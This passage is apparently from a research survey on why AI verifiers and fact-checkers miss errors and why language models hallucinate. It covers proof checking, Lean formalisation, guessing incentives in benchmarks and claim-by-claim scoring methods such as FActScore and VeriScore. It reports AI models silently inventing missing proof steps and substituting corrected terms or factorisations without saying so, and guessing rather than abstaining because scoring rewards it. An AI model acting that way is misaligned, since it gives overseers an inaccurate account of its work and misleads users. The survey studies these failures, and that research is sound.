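### Why verifiers accept bad proofs

Newer models do better but still accept some bad proofs for reasons that are easy to recognise. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on olympiad proofs that experts had graded. Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

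They then read proofs that the verifiers had wrongly accepted and found two recurring failures. In one, the verifier paraphrased the flawed reasoning and marked it as valid. In the other, it detected a gap, invented the missing justification and credited the proof with it. Models that checked citations made a similar mistake when they corrected a wrong term, without reporting the change, before judging the sentence.

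Asking models to check proofs more strictly doesn't solve this. When one prompt required a strict check of every step, models caught nearly all the bad proofs but also rejected many good ones. The prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by as much as 27.3 percentage points. Naik and colleagues suggest that a verifier working strictly line by line may miss how a proof's overall structure resolves an apparent problem in one step.

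A cleverer prompt uses the model's habit of filling gaps by asking the verifier to repair the proof, then reject the original if the repair was more than trivial. Naik and colleagues combined prompts of this kind with general ones in a set of 12 calls, and accepted a proof only if it passed at least 8. This raised the balanced accuracy of the smaller models by up to 9.1 points. Much of their apparent lack of mathematical ability was therefore a failure to look for the right thing.

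Sometimes the verifier does lack knowledge. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes flawed research proofs that used a rigorous-looking form to present false mathematical facts unfamiliar to the verifier. Its method makes the verifier trace each outside fact a step relies on, and it rejected every invalid proof in a set of 21. The set is tiny, but the result agrees with Xu and colleagues' finding that a Wikipedia passage helped their detector identify inference errors.

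### Errors in research papers

A research paper may run to a hundred pages and depend on dozens of other papers, while an olympiad solution fits on a page or two. Barkallah and colleagues built two tests from research mathematics. The first uses 109 known errors from 100 papers whose authors later announced that a particular lemma or theorem contained an error. Experts made these mistakes and at first overlooked them, so they are a better guide than inserted errors, which *K2-Horizon* (2026) warns can be unnatural.

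Their method, called pseudo-formalisation, has a model rewrite a proof as small modules. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument that connects them, all in ordinary language. The model then checks one module at a time. In the olympiad solution about d and −d, the rewrite put the statement the proof had established next to the step that needed a stronger one, and the model detected the mismatch.

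This worked better than asking the same model to read the whole paper, but both approaches still missed roughly 40% of the known errors after eight attempts with GPT-5.4 mini. They also flagged several other places per paper. Some of those may be real errors that the authors never announced, so the test doesn't measure how many flags were false.

The second test avoids that problem. It uses model-written proofs from the project described in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), in which mathematicians set problems from their own unpublished research and referees reported what was wrong with each proof. Barkallah and colleagues kept 16 proofs with 24 errors. Given a whole proof at once, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and 76% of its objections matched one that the referees had raised. When it checked the proofs module by module, it found 66% of the errors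 at about the same precision.

They also added a preliminary check of whether the proof addressed the assigned problem. Step-level checking can't detect a correct solution to a different problem, because every step may be correct. The test is probably easier than real refereeing, since Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs on which all the referees agreed.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, start from the idea that confirming a suspected error is easier than finding one. Their system, OSVerify, has two parts. A proposer goes through the solution at several levels of detail and lists everything that might be wrong. A validator then considers each suspicion separately and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious. If p(e) is the share of repeated checks that judge suspicion e to be serious, the whole proof gets the score

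s = the largest p(e) among all suspicions e

and the system rejects the proof if s passes a threshold. One serious error is enough, however good the rest is.

With gpt-oss-120b, a deliberately chosen, fairly weak model, judging whole research-level solutions gave an AUC of 0.68, while judging specific suspected errors gave 0.90. When methods could reject no more than 5% of sound proofs, sixteen votes on each whole proof caught 36% of the invalid research proofs, and OSVerify caught 58%.

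These figures are rough. The set has only 35 sound proofs, so the 5% limit allows only one wrong rejection, and Nie and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same proofs they used for the scores. But voting had the same advantage, so the comparison between the methods is fairer than either figure alone.

With stronger models, OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of 11 mathematics preprints that OpenAI had released. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's models had missed. The main results still held after revision, so a paper with a true conclusion can still mislead anyone who reuses one of its lemmas.

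One of the clearest cases is a proof about the Manin constant, a question in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. *On The Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) reports that ChatGPT-6 Pro found the proof after persistent prompting by Ping Nie, who had not previously studied number theory. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify then found an error that affected three places, which the authors could fix.

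Shurui Liu co-wrote both papers and helped to develop OSVerify, so this success is reported by the tool's own developers. The report is still useful evidence about the twelve reviews that missed the error. If each review had been an independent test with even a 30% chance of finding it, all twelve would have missed it only about 1% of the time. Either the error was very hard for these models to detect, or they shared a blind spot. Either way, more reviews of the same kind would have added little.

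### Programs that solve the wrong problem

Outside mathematics, a solution to the wrong problem can be especially hard to notice if a computer runs it and returns a sensible answer. In optimisation, for example, a user describes a decision, such as which warehouses to open. A language model turns the description into variables, constraints and a quantity to minimise, then writes code for a solver. Developers often test such systems by comparing the best value the solver finds with a reference value.

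Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *OptArgus* that this test is too weak. If a rule requires opening exactly two warehouses and the language model writes "at most two", both versions give the same answer whenever two is the cheapest number. When costs change, the faulty version may give a plan with only one. They therefore count a result as correct only if the mathematical model expresses the problem the user described and the code implements that model.

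Specialists labelled all 6,292 results from 13 language models that were each given 484 problems. For some models, up to 31.1% of the results with the right optimal value still contained an error of this kind. The most common errors concerned variables, such as allowing a fractional number of trucks.

A single model that checked the description, the mathematics and the code together reached an F1 of 0.52 on these results. OptArgus, which divides the work among specialised checkers for the objective, the variables, the constraints and the code, reached 0.62. The larger improvement was a drop in false alarms. Of 484 results that specialists had confirmed as correct, the single model flagged 52% as wrong and OptArgus flagged 15%.

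Even so, the best score is modest, even though the checkers had both the user's description and a complete formal model to compare it with. A reader of an ordinary essay has to work out what question the argument was supposed to answer, and often nobody wrote it down precisely.

### From a real study to a false claim

Arguments about science can go wrong even when they describe a study accurately. *Missci* (Glockner and colleagues, 2024) is a dataset of 208 false health claims that misuse real publications. It represents each claim as an argument with this structure:

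accurate premise + one or more fallacious premises → false claim

Suppose a study finds that a substance blocks a virus in cell cultures. A text reports this finding accurately, then concludes that the substance protects people from the virus. The conclusion relies on the false premise that whatever works in cell cultures works in people. The text never states this premise, and most readers would see that it is doubtful if it did.

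In the test, a model receives the accurate premise, the false claim and the relevant information about the study. It has to write out the hidden premise and assign it to one of nine classes of fallacy. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2024) introduced an extension called Missci-Plus, which links the fallacies to passages in the misused studies. The reader may need those passages because the false claim often leaves out the detail that undermines it, such as that the experiment used only cells.

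The task differs from checking a citation, which would mean comparing "the substance blocks the virus in cell cultures" with the paper and finding full support. In the pump example, the hidden premise is that whatever happens just before an outbreak ends must have ended it. In Missci, however, the model is told that the claim is false, so Missci measures how well a model explains a known fallacy. Finding a fallacy in a long text, among many sound arguments, is harder.

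### Formal proof

The strongest safeguard against wrong reasoning is to have a computer check every step. In Lean, a language for formal proofs, the author writes definitions, theorems and proofs as code. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so writing "it follows" can't replace a missing step. An author can leave a gap only by marking it with the keyword "sorry" or by adding an assumption, and the software can list both.

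This has changed what a proof by a language model is worth. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's model Claude. Liu describes the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean with a short explanatory note, not a conventional paper. No group of referees could read that much, but they don't have to, because a computer can check it.

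Proofs in prose have no such protection. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model, about half of them unverified. Liu reports that within days three were withdrawn because of a sign error and fourteen were revised. *Imaginary quadratic fields of class number at most 2000* (2026) uses a result from an OpenAI manuscript that also had a Lean proof, and sensibly relies on the Lean proof instead of the manuscript's text.

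### What a formal proof leaves to the reader

A proof assistant's kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it can't check that this statement has the same meaning as the prose. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of formal mathematics with language models, therefore treats fidelity to the intended mathematics as needing separate evidence.

Even specialists make mistakes when they formalise theorem statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) spent ten months translating the main theorems of 50 papers into Lean by hand. They reviewed every statement themselves and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol audit the results. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations.

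For another seven papers, the audits found that the published theorem was false as written, usually because it omitted a trivial condition. One theorem gave an upper bound on a positive quantity in terms of log ℓ. The bound fails when ℓ is 1, because log ℓ is then 0, so the theorem needs ℓ to be at least 2. Expert readers supply such conditions without thinking, but anyone formalizing the theorem in Lean has to write them down.

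Checking a statement is much less work than checking a proof. A reader of the Riemann hypothesis proof can ignore most of the 17 million lines but has to understand the few that state the theorem, along with the definitions they use. Some fields don't yet have the definitions needed to state their theorems. Browning and colleagues found that many theorems in areas such as symplectic geometry are currently practically impossible to state in Lean.

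A formal proof of a theorem also gives little evidence that a prose proof of the same theorem is correct. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the false factorisation described earlier and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The model substituted the correct factorisation without noting the change and returned a valid proof. Someone who saw only that the code compiled might have concluded that the original argument was right.

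Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper controls a function using four additional derivatives, while the closest Lean version needs five, which makes the Lean result weaker. The researchers don't claim that the paper's version is wrong, and the difference doesn't affect the main theorem, which Lean confirms. But a reader who wants to reuse the lemma as printed can't rely on the Lean proof.

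They also prove that resolving every possible ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than any problem that a computer can solve in general. No program can therefore guarantee a faithful translation of every text, but this worst-case result doesn't show that translating a typical paper is hopeless. In practice, translation is possible but takes a lot of work. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) sorted 21,651 review comments and reports from one such project, and 55.2% of them concerned the mathematics and its agreement with the original paper.

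Most arguments in long texts are not mathematical, and the hard part of checking them in a formal language would be judging the premises. Lean would accept the conclusion about the Broad Street pump if someone supplied the false premise that a measure causes any decline that comes before or after it. Formalizing the argument would help by making that premise visible, but a person would still have to reject it.

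The medical test raises the same issue. The 9% figure is right only if the people who take the test are as likely to be ill as anyone else. If a clinic tests only patients with symptoms, and 10% of those have the disease, a positive result from the same test means about a 92% chance of illness. Lean can confirm the arithmetic for both figures, but choosing between them requires knowing who takes the test.

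## How training and generation produce errors that read well

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token. In post-training, they adjust it with example answers, human preferences and automatic rewards. Both stages can favour a false statement over "I don't know". Generation adds more errors because the model continues from whatever it has already written.

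### Likely text and true text

Pretraining rewards a model for giving high probability to text that people wrote. To show why this produces false statements, Kalai and colleagues compare writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. In the judging task, half of the statements come from correct text and half are random picks from E. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. They prove that

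error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Here δ is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the accepted statements and their real frequency. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can only guess whether a given date is correct, and it will be wrong about half the time. There are 364 wrong dates for one right date, so the ratio of valid answers to errors, |V| ÷ |E|, is tiny, and nearly every date the model writes will be wrong. Across many such facts, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training text. Grammar, spelling and the names of capital cities recur constantly, so the model gets them right, even in a sentence that contains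 an invented detail.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of invented definitions. When asked what PGGB stands for, ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy" and Claude named an investment fund. All three were wrong, but the first two answers fit the four letters, and matching the letters is the part of the task that follows a pattern.

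Models can also hallucinate when they have the relevant knowledge. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examined 18 Qwen and Llama models. In 16% to 47% of the hallucinations by instruction-tuned models, the correct concept still had a probability of at least 20% when the model committed to an answer. This share rose with model size. Such errors can happen because a model chooses between wordings, and the probability of one meaning may be split across several of them. Suppose three wordings of the right definition have a probability of 15% each, and one wording of a wrong definition has 30%. The right meaning is more likely overall, but a model that picks the most likely wording will give the wrong definition.

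A familiar phrase can also make a model more likely to write the wrong continuation. In an example from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025), a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the association with "Elton John" even where he is the wrong answer. Similarly, a fall in cases after a public health measure may make a model more likely to write "therefore", though this is only a conjecture.

Kalai and colleagues' proof covers bad arguments in principle, since its set of errors, E, can contain any plausible error, but most of their examples are short facts. One exception involves the models of the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of", so it has no basis for preferring "her mind" to "his mind". Current models use the whole text and avoid this mistake. A conclusion introduced by "therefore"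 can fail in a similar way on a larger scale, by fitting the sentence before it but conflicting with a date several pages back.

The proof applies to models straight after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program could avoid hallucination entirely by answering only what it can look up in a database or work out with a calculator, and responding "I don't know" to everything else. Post-training could therefore remove many of these errors if developers rewarded models for saying "I don't know" when they lack the answer.

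### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a test instead deducts t ÷ (1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and a model has a probability c of being right. Its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The average score from answering is above zero only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.2 points on average by answering, while one that is 70% sure loses 0.2. With t = 0, there is no penalty, so even a wild guess is worth making.

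Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but under its grading guide an honest "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got over three quarters wrong. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

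They also tested how scoring affects whether a simple safeguard is worth using. The model answers a question twice, compares its answers and abstains if they disagree. The table gives average scores on SimpleQA. In the last two columns, the prompt stated the scoring rule, which deducted one point for a wrong answer.

| Model | Usual accuracy | Usual accuracy with safeguard | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and safeguard |
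|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. Without the safeguard, every model scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 points, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question.

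The experiment shows what the usual scoring favours, but not how much of the models' guessing came from developers trying to raise such scores. Kalai and colleagues say that evaluations encourage guessing without directly causing hallucinations. The argument applies most directly to definitions, where a model can either answer or decline. In a long text, abstaining may mean leaving out a doubtful detail or keeping a "may" from the source, and right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for that either.

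The same problem affects reasoning when the reward depends only on the final answer. A proof with a false factorisation but a true conclusion would get the same reward as a sound one. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that such rewards don't account for the steps in between. Another survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more. One explanation it gives is that infrequent final-answer rewards make training unstable and keep the model's predictions uncertain.

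### Continuing from earlier errors

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 often supported wrong answers with claims that it rejected in a separate session. They attributed this "snowballing" to GPT-4 committing to an answer too early. Its first token was yes or no 95.67% of the time, but the questions needed more steps of reasoning than a model can do while producing one token. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering, it still supported about 95% of the wrong answers that remained with claims it rejected separately.

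These were extreme cases. Every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a bias towards one opening word partly explains GPT-4's average accuracy of 16.6%. Results were more varied in later experiments.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks with many turns. Models made more new errors when their own history contained more errors, and this happened in larger models too. But with thinking switched on, Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

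Thinking protected models less in *Contextual Drag* (2026). Cheng, Zhu and colleagues gave 11 reasoning models a wrong solution to a problem and told them to check it before writing their own. The figures below are averages over four sets of competition mathematics problems.

| Model | Correct without a draft | Correct after one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
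| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

The strongest models lost little accuracy. Telling the weaker models that the draft was wrong did not remove its effect. In a puzzle where the player combines four numbers to make 24, the models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without it. GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate as it kept revising its own answers, while a majority vote over independent attempts improved steadily.

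Recognising an error and recovering from it seem to be separate abilities. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that large models identified irrelevant thoughts almost perfectly, but struggled to recover when the researchers inserted the same thoughts into the models' own reasoning. Reasoning training helps models recover on some tasks. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that thinking models recovered from failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-tuned models on tasks that reward step-by-step work. On LogiQA2, a test of logical reading, the ordinary models recovered more often.

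A false premise may do more damage than a wrong draft because nothing marks the premise as something to check. *PHRBench* (2026) added either a true or a false statement to questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Some of the false statements contradicted a scientific principle or relied on an outdated theory, much like a wrong definition early in a text. Across 18 models, accuracy was 7.7 percentage points lower with the false statement than with the true one. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 44.7%, though its answers averaged only about 45 tokens, which left little room for written corrections. Models seldom both corrected the premise and reached the right answer.

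Mistakes in earlier turns of a conversation can have a similar effect. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), GPT-4.1's success on a spatial problem hardly predicted whether it would solve the same problem after giving two wrong answers (a correlation of 0.13). The correlation was higher for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.52) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.73).

Chakrabarti found that in long factual texts, larger models began more accurately but deteriorated more as they went on. On one set of prompts, 63% of Qwen3-0.6B's claims were unsupported at the start, and this rate had risen by about 14% in relative terms by the end. Qwen3-32B started at 11%, with a relative increase of about 153%. These figures imply final rates of roughly 72% for the smaller model and 28% for the larger one, so the larger model was still far more accurate at the end, although Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable.

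The same experiments help explain why later errors read smoothly. The model's uncertainty about its next token rose at the start of an unsupported claim and halved within one token, while its disagreement with a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. The sentence becomes easy to continue almost immediately, even though its premise is still wrong.

Passing text between agents can then hide the original error. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false numbers through four stages, with each agent working from the previous agent's text. As the numbers became part of a narrative and then of an edited conclusion, GPT-4o's detection rate fell by 21.1 percentage points. A check after the first stage, when the errors were still plain figures to compare with a reference, caught 75.4% of them. The vague statement about "managed capabilities" in AI-Q's report developed in a similar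 way.

### Learning its own inventions

A reasoning model may generate a false statement, detect the mistake and still reach the right answer. This is useful for solving problems, but training on such reasoning can make the model memorize the false statement. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) tested this in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*.

Researchers trained six open models from the Qwen and Olmo families on 3,609 questions from each of two collections. One contained trivia, and the other contained questions about articles and stories used in an extra round of pretraining. Each model wrote several attempts at each question. The training method, GRPO, made attempts more likely if their final answer was correct and less likely if it was wrong, without checking the reasoning. If a model wrote that Mount Everest was in Arizona, then corrected itself and answered the question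 correctly, training also reinforced the sentence about Arizona.

GPT-4.1-mini picked out false statements from the reasoning in successful attempts. It turned each one into a multiple-choice question in which the false statement counted as the "right" option. For a false statement h, the memorisation score was

m(h) = average recall of h at later points in training − recall of h just before the update

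Recall of false statements the models were trained on rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false statements about questions outside the training set. The increase was larger for the trained statements in all twelve combinations of model and collection. The effect per statement is small, but the models had many to memorise, because 27% to 55% of the sentences in their reasoning contained a false statement.

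In the trivia test, models memorised statements they retracted about as strongly as those they did not retract, with an average difference of 0.08 points. The reward applies to the whole attempt, so it reinforces the false statement along with the correction.

Memorisation was strongest for hard questions, and the way GRPO works may explain why. It compares each attempt with the others on the same question. In its standard form, if a share p of attempts succeed, each successful one gets the weight

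√((1 − p) ÷ p)

If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of about 2.6, but if seven succeed, each gets about 0.4. Training therefore reinforces a false statement in a lone successful attempt about seven times as strongly as it would in one of seven successful attempts. In mathematics, this weighting helps a model learn a rare good strategy, but a trivia question has no strategy to learn.

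Training also made models less likely to reject their own inventions. After training had reinforced the false statement, models chose "None of the above" 7.23 percentage points less often when it was an option. This is more direct evidence that rewards can reduce abstention than the scoring argument is. Models also retained the false statements through a second round of training. A standard penalty for drifting from the starting model reduced the score by only about half a point.

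Choosing a false statement from a list is easier than producing it in a text, so the score does not measure how often these inventions reappear in ordinary answers. Atmakuru and Goyal also found that the probability of generating them rose. Their comparison can't fully separate the effect of rewarding a false statement from the effect of training on its topic, because the models did not train on the control questions at all.

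### Signals that a name is known

According to Obeso and colleagues, two 2025 studies, by Ferrando and colleagues and by Lindsey and colleagues, found directions in a model's activations that correspond to whether the model has information about an entity. These directions influence whether the model attempts an answer or abstains.

Such a signal could go wrong if it responded to a name that only looks familiar, and the model would then try to answer without the facts it needs. This would fit a result from *PhantomBench*, where models had a weak tendency to explain invented terms more often when the terms closely resembled real ones. But the benchmark measured only answers, so the link to internal signals is a hypothesis.

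### How often current models guess

Differences between recent models show that developers can change the tendency to guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate" on its AA-Omniscience test. This is how often a model guesses instead of abstaining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The figure for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), and the others from *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

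| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The SimpleQA scores that Kalai and colleagues published allow a rough comparison with older models. Without a stated scoring rule, Gemini 3 Pro got 71% of questions right, and its score with one point deducted for each error was 0.43. It must have answered about 28% wrongly and abstained on about 1%, a hallucination rate of roughly 97%. The same calculation gives about 92% for Grok 4, 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. The two tests use different questions, but that difference alone can't explain Google's drop from 97% to 11% or less.

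A low rate does not necessarily mean fewer wrong answers overall. A model that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on the other 10 has a rate of 100%. A model that answers 40 correctly and guesses wrongly on 12 of the other 60 has a rate of only 20%, but makes two more errors.

### Which errors the evidence covers

Most of these experiments use short questions because the answers are easy to grade. The table shows how far the evidence for each cause applies to subtle errors in long texts.

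| Cause | Short factual answers | Invented definitions | Misleading paraphrase | Wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining favours likely text | Proved for arbitrary facts | Covered by the proof, with PGGB as an example | Not tested | Covered in principle, but not tested on arguments |
| Scoring rewards guessing | Argued from incentives, with a test of scoring rules | Same argument, not tested separately | Not tested | Argued for final-answer rewards |
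| Earlier errors lead to later ones | Shown | Partly shown, with false premises | Partly shown, in chains of agents | Shown, mainly in weaker models |
| Training fixes inventions in memory | Shown with multiple-choice questions | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| A familiar name triggers an answer | Signals for known entities shown; false triggering is a hypothesis | Hypothesis | Not tested | Not tested |

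The causes of misleading paraphrase are the least understood. Peters and Chin-Yee came closest to a causal test when they found that lowering the temperature made overly broad summaries less likely. Training was the same at both temperatures, so at least part of the distortion came from how words were sampled.

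## Checking a text claim by claim

Someone who has to check a finished text usually can't change the model that wrote it. The standard approach is claim-by-claim checking, which splits a text into atomic facts, checks each against evidence and adds up the results. It has five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into short statements.
2. It rewrites each statement to make sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name.
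3. A search finds evidence for each statement.
4. A language model judges whether the evidence supports the statement.
5. A formula turns the judgements into a score, usually the share of statements that have support.

Suppose a splitter turns the Broad Street paragraph into eleven statements. Eight give names, dates and counts, and a good history of the outbreak supports them all. The false claim that removing the handle ended the outbreak could also pass because some published articles repeat it, and a lenient judge might accept the statement about Whitehead. Only the statement about the "source-arrest interval" clearly lacks support, because a search for the term finds nothing. The paragraph would then score 10 out of 11, or 91%, although its account of how the outbreak ended is wrong. The dates that refute that account are among the eleven statements, but no step compares the statements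 with one another.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

FActScore, the method that Min and colleagues published in 2023, set the pattern. The score of a text y is

f(y) = number of atomic facts in y that the source supports ÷ number of atomic facts in y

The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold for them. They asked three systems about 183 people and had annotators check the answers. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searched the web, 71.5%.

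Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. The best variant for each system gave scores within two percentage points of the human ones. But this comparison uses only totals, in which wrongly accepted facts cancel out wrongly rejected ones, so it doesn't show that the automatic version judged 98% of facts correctly. Randomly marking half the facts as supported would have missed InstructGPT's score by only 7.5 points.

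In 2024, Wei and colleagues adapted the method to other subjects with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE uses Google instead of Wikipedia, rewrites facts that contain vague references and drops those it considers irrelevant. It also deals with a loophole in the supported share, which a model can raise by writing only what is safe. If a text makes N statements, S of them have support and a full answer should have K supported statements, then

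P = S ÷ N

R = the smaller of S ÷ K and 1

Here P is precision and R is recall, and F1@K combines them in the same way as F1.

Bang and colleagues report that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in SAFE's tests, at 92.8%, but its F1@64 was 73.5%. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest F1@64, at 95.0%.

F1@K has the opposite weakness. With K = 20, a text with 10 statements, all supported, scores 67%, while a text with 30 statements, 6 of them unsupported, scores 89%. A reader who needs every statement to be right would prefer the shorter text.

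Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, kept this measure but changed what counts as a claim. SAFE split one sentence into separate statements that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, that one error would count three times. VeriScore instead extracts "verifiable claims", each of which describes one event or state with the necessary details, such as time and place. The splitter receives up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting step. VeriScore skips advice, fiction and opinion. Three raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements.

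| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Atomic fact | Atomic fact, rewritten to stand alone | Verifiable claim with its modifiers |
| What it checks | Everything | Everything it considers relevant | Only claims that evidence could settle |
| Evidence | Wikipedia | Google results | Google results |
| Score | Supported share | F1@K | F1@K |

The approach is still in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for example, uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 checking the claims.

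### What the method does well

Claim-by-claim checking produces a list of statements, each with its evidence and verdict. An editor can use the list to find which sentences to fix, which a single score for the whole document doesn't allow, and can check any verdict that looks doubtful. The method also gives partial credit, so a text with one error in thirty facts scores higher than one that is mostly invented.

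The method works best on wrong names, dates and numbers, which require little interpretation. Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported statements by PerplexityAI and found that ten conflicted with a single Wikipedia sentence in a word, name or number. In one, PerplexityAI wrote that the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen in November 2023, but the date on Wikipedia was November 2020. When two annotators checked the same biographies, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the facts, depending on which system had written the biographies.

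Automatic scores also follow human ones closely in this setting. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between VeriScore's results and human scores on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, with a large Qwen3.5 model doing the checking. A developer can use such a score to find out cheaply which of two models invents more biographical details.

### What each step can lose

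Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose the relation it asserts. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that a 1968 karate championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. The victory and the reputation can both be real even if the victory did little for the reputation. VeriScore can keep such a sentence whole, but long claims are harder to check. Its claims averaged 12 words in answers to questions from a Reddit forum, compared with 7 for FActScore's biographical facts.

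Rewriting a statement to stand alone can remove a qualifier or add one. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger give the example that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. Without the year and the exclusion, the claim becomes that France has 64.5 million people, and a source that includes the overseas departments would contradict it. The method would then report an error that isn't in the text. They also found that VeriScore sometimes added details that were not in the text, so the judge assessed a claim that the text didn't contain.

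*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) tells its splitter to keep negations, quantities, times and words such as "may". This should help with distorted citations, where the only error can be a missing "may". But the splitter works on one sentence at a time, so it can't keep a relation between two sentences.

Search results often neither support nor contradict a claim. When annotators compared 320 of VeriScore's claims with search results, they found support for 55% and a contradiction for 3%. The results for the other 42% were inconclusive. One claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers in the form of stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No search result mentioned both the period and the stuffed tigers, so the claim counted as unsupported, although nothing contradicted it.

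VeriScore gives contradicted and inconclusive claims a single label because contradictions are so rare. An invented term therefore gets the same label as a true statement that no search result contains. A wrong definition of a real term is just as hard to check if the results use the term without defining it. Song and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell whether an unsupported claim is a hallucination.

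The judge can also accept too many unsupported claims. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ElementCheck*, tested GPT-4o mini on sentences from long answers. With ten search results per sentence, it accepted 94.5% of the supported sentences but rejected only 16.1% of the unsupported ones. More evidence lowered the rejection rate further, to 10.9% with twenty results and 8.9% with passages from the full text of web pages. Wang and colleagues suggest that irrelevant material distracted the judge. When they turned the uncertain parts of a sentence into new claims and searched again, the judge rejected 52.0% of the unsupported sentences and still accepted 88.9% of the supported ones.

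The final score gives a trivial fact the same weight as one the argument depends on. It also does not measure what the text leaves out.

### True statements that mislead together

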